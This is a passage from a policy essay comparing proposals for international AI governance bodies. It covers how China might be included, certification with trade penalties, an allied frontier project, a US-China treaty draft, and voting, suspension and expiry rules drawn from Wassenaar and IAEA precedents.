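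China could join at either of the lower levels. The Network could make its government an associate, or give observer status to individual Chinese institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built a widely used evaluation platform. Adan and colleagues suggest trying this in project groups with a fixed end date, so that a partnership that went badly would end with the project.

The tiers sort countries by capacity, but China would be in a lower tier mainly because the others distrust it. China launched its own institute three months after the proposal. The members could have called the institute too undeveloped for core membership, but that argument would weaken as the institute grew. China might also refuse a rank below Canada's or Singapore's. Publishing a separate security test for core members would be more honest, though China would probably resent that too.

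The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, let like-minded non-members adhere to their AI commitments without joining, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Non-members can also take on demanding obligations. Taiwan, for example, considers itself bound by the principles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI could cover Taiwan's chipmakers without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state.

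Adherence would suit China less well, because it would have to follow rules that its competitors wrote and could change. China has copied parts of Wassenaar's lists, but only the parts it chose. An adherent can also drop a rule quietly, and the members may have no procedure for objecting. Adherence is therefore a reasonable way to spread test methods but a poor way to secure a limit on training.

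### Allies first, rivals on conditions

Belfield sees an advantage in having all the main developers' governments in one agency, since no country could then gain by undercutting the others on safety. But he expects an international AI agency to start with American allies alone. He cites the general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip export controls, and allied fears of espionage.

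He argues that his plan to sell advanced chips only to countries with approved safeguards would treat China better than the controls in force when he wrote, which offered it no way to regain access. China could not avoid the safeguard requirement by stockpiling chips, because they fall behind the frontier within a few years, though it might eventually avoid it by making its own.

James Lewis, in his notes for CSIS, recommends a small start for export controls too. He cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, which began with a few states that made the technology and shared political principles. China applied to join in 2004, but the members did not let it in. A government that changes its laws to qualify for a club therefore can't be sure that the founders will admit it, especially if any one of them can block its entry.

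Founders could make the offer more credible by publishing the conditions, letting a technical body judge whether an applicant had met them, and admitting applicants by a two-thirds vote. Some founders would resist this, since a country might meet every technical condition while threatening a founder militarily. Starting with committed states can protect a strict standard, as Downs and his colleagues argued, but it doesn't help while a rival whose restraint the members need remains outside.

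### Certification with trade consequences

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, whose regulation of AI meets common standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal draws on the international regulation of aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

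The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect their own companies and the organisation would check the regulators' work, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies for them. The scheme would cover only civilian AI.

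China could in principle earn a certificate whatever its relations with the United States. But someone would have to decide whether Chinese regulators enforced the rules, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They also treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, so China might still get no chips even if it were certified.

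The trade penalty works best against countries that can't retaliate. As more manufacturers use AI, a ban on goods made with Chinese AI could cover a large part of China's exports, and customs officers would struggle to identify those goods. Participating states could strengthen the ban by making it a condition of their own certification. Governments would then have to change their laws to stop enforcing it, whereas sanctions usually don't start until governments act. But if one large market left, others might follow.

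The standards could also reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. The licensing threshold should then fall, but explaining why would tell competitors that such a method exists. A government could recommend the lower threshold without giving its reasons, though other members would be less likely to agree.

### An allied project that reassures its rivals

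Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build frontier models together. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' financial contributions affected their access to the technology and contracts. He estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could require a 5-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, which allies could share.

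The project would exclude China, since Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. But he thinks an allied project could signal peaceful intent better than a purely American one, partly because several governments would share control. The last phase of his plan is to reach agreements with adversaries. For example, the allies might promise not to train models above an agreed scale and let Chinese experts check the project's records of computation.

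For China to believe such a promise, the allies would have to open one of their most valuable sites to some form of inspection. Even then, inspectors could confirm how much computation the project had used but not what its governments intended to do with the results. Chinese leaders might see the project as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage and respond with racing or sabotage. Belfield ranks the allied project above private and national ones on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility.

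### A treaty that starts with both powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes starting with the United States and China. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Neither country could usefully stop alone, and together they would still need to recruit or pressure the rest of the world.

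The draft treaty creates an executive council with the two countries as its first members. Both must agree to any new policy, and either can overrule the technical staff. The council can add members, and it can invite other parties to join debates but not vote. For most states, this would amount to associate membership in a body that controlled their access to AI chips. They could suggest amendments, but the council could adopt or reject amendments without these states' consent.

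The mutual veto makes it safer for both powers to join, but it could also prevent enforcement. An urgent inspection of a suspected hidden site needs the council's unanimous approval, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the inspected state cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The treaty could prevent such vetoes by denying a government a vote on inspections of its own territory.

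Under another provision, the technical staff must pass everything they receive to both powers. If Japan reported a suspected site in China, the Chinese government would learn of the report, perhaps in time to move the chips. This conflicts with the draft's commitment to protect the intelligence that governments supply.

The researchers acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. They outline gradual steps, starting with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels, annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two powers would negotiate limits only after these steps. The two powers' pledge on nuclear weapons and their current dialogue resemble the early steps, but neither government has accepted a treaty as the goal.

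Some statements by Chinese officials fit parts of the plan. MIRI quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework". China may therefore want rules on loss of control but prefer to negotiate them in a wide forum. MIRI collected these statements to show that cooperation is possible, so the selection is probably optimistic.

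### Separate bodies for separate tasks

Governments could also leave sensitive testing to an allied group, handle restraint and urgent warnings between the United States and China, and discuss wider questions in a forum open to every state. The MIRI draft points out that nuclear governance developed through separate agreements, with the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START arms treaties each doing a different job, and predicts that AI rules would also end up in several agreements.

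Parallel bodies can support one another. Trager and colleagues suggest that a global minimum standard could coexist with stricter standards among allies. Adan and colleagues want the Network to give technical help to UN bodies, which could give the Network some of the UN bodies' legitimacy. Guey and colleagues describe admitting members by shared values and admitting every sovereign state as two theories of what an AI institution is for. Parallel bodies let governments act on both.

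This is roughly the present arrangement, though nobody designed it as a whole. Its main problem is that useful information may not pass from one body to another. If the Network found that a small training run could produce a dangerous ability, participants in the US-China dialogue would need to know, but the Chinese side would depend on American officials to tell them. Separate talks also make it harder to trade a concession on inspections for one on testing.

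A dispute in one institution need not stop the work of others. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, citing Western support for Ukraine, but it remained in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### Voting, suspension and expiry

The IAEA gives powerful states lasting influence but no individual veto over its choice of leader. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. A director general needs the votes of two-thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for the states with the most computing power, so that the United States and China always took part.

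Weighted voting can produce almost any balance of power, depending on each member's share of the votes and the threshold for a decision. Suppose the United States had 45 percent of the votes, China 25 percent and everyone else 30 percent. If decisions needed 70 percent, the United States could block one alone but China could not. If they needed 80 percent, either country could block one alone. Negotiators would therefore argue about the threshold as much as they now argue about membership.

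The table applies several possible rules to Wassenaar after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

| Rule | Likely effect on the deadlock |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote on control lists | Most of the blocked controls would probably have passed |
| Suspension by a two-thirds vote | Members could have removed Russia's veto and stopped sharing information with it |
| Graded access to information | Russia would have learned less but could still have blocked new controls |
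| Five-year memberships, renewed by the other members' votes | No effect until 2026 |
| Controls that expire unless all members renew them | Russia could also have ended existing controls |

Under a two-thirds rule, 28 of Wassenaar's 42 members could have approved the blocked controls. The 26 EU states in Wassenaar later adopted those controls without Russia, so they would have needed only two more votes, which the United States and Japan could have supplied. Russia could still have sold the goods, but the other governments would have had a common list years earlier.

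The founders might not have agreed on such a rule in 1995. Russia might have stayed out of a body in which NATO members could outvote it, and several American allies had only just escaped what they saw as American domination of CoCom. A two-thirds vote to suspend a member might have been easier to accept, because members would use it only in a crisis.

Suspension is usually better than expulsion in a restraint agreement, because a suspended state can lose privileges while remaining bound by its obligations. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights after it used chemical weapons, but Syria was still bound by the ban. In a denial regime, expulsion makes more sense once a member has become one of the regime's targets.

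Expiry dates are less useful when relations change suddenly. If members had renewed one another's seats every five years from 1996, they would have renewed Russia's in 2021, a few months before the invasion. The next renewal would have come in 2026, after the EU had found a way around the veto. Short terms work better for trial projects and emergency rules. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff can lower a training threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This lets the institution respond quickly to a new discovery without leaving the final decision to unelected officials.

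### A worked case

Suppose governments want one body to test models jointly, warn members of AI incidents and check compliance with a limit on training computation. The same four questions about China have different answers for each task.

| Question | Joint tests | Incident warnings | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is China's restraint the aim? | No | No, but its prompt reports are | Yes |
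| What would China learn? | Test methods, and perhaps how to get more out of a model | What went wrong, and some clues to weaknesses | Where other members keep their chips and roughly how they use them |
| Could it block the others? | Only if every member must approve each test | Not if each member can send warnings freely | Yes, if inspections need its consent |
| What would it do if left out? | Run its own tests | Perhaps keep its accidents to itself | Continue training while the members held back |
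| Membership this suggests | Allies, with China in chosen projects | As many states as possible | The United States and China as full parties |

In testing, the allies lose less by excluding China than they might expect. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their models, so foreign institutes can test those without China's help. The best American models are closed, so in joint tests of unreleased systems the United States might give more than it received. However, a Chinese company would probably take a warning about its model more seriously if a Chinese institute had helped run the test. That benefit will matter more to people who worry most about the release of a dangerous Chinese model than to those who worry most about losing the American lead.

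Membership should be widest for incident warnings. The body could send every government a description of an attack and its warning signs, but share details of unfixed software flaws only with those that could help repair them. Members would still disagree about whether to include China in the smaller group. Chinese engineers maintain software that much of the world uses, but early access to the details could also help Chinese hackers.

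The training limit needs both leading powers to take part, so the disagreement is about whether to have one at all. Someone who expects inspectors to catch large violations would accept China as a full party, with a vote on the rules but not on inspections of its own sites. Someone who thinks a secret training run would probably go undetected might prefer to keep the American lead and rely on allied precautions, even if both people agreed about China's intentions.

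The three tasks could still share an institution if each had its own rules. Changes to the training limit might need both American and Chinese consent. The allies could run sensitive tests in a separate group, and any member could send an incident warning without a vote. Supporters of a single body could argue that China would have more to lose by cheating, since it could also lose the other benefits. Critics could reply that a government might suspend all its cooperation over an unrelated dispute, as Russia did with New START. If that happened during a crisis over Taiwan, the warnings could stop when a mistaken report would be most dangerous.
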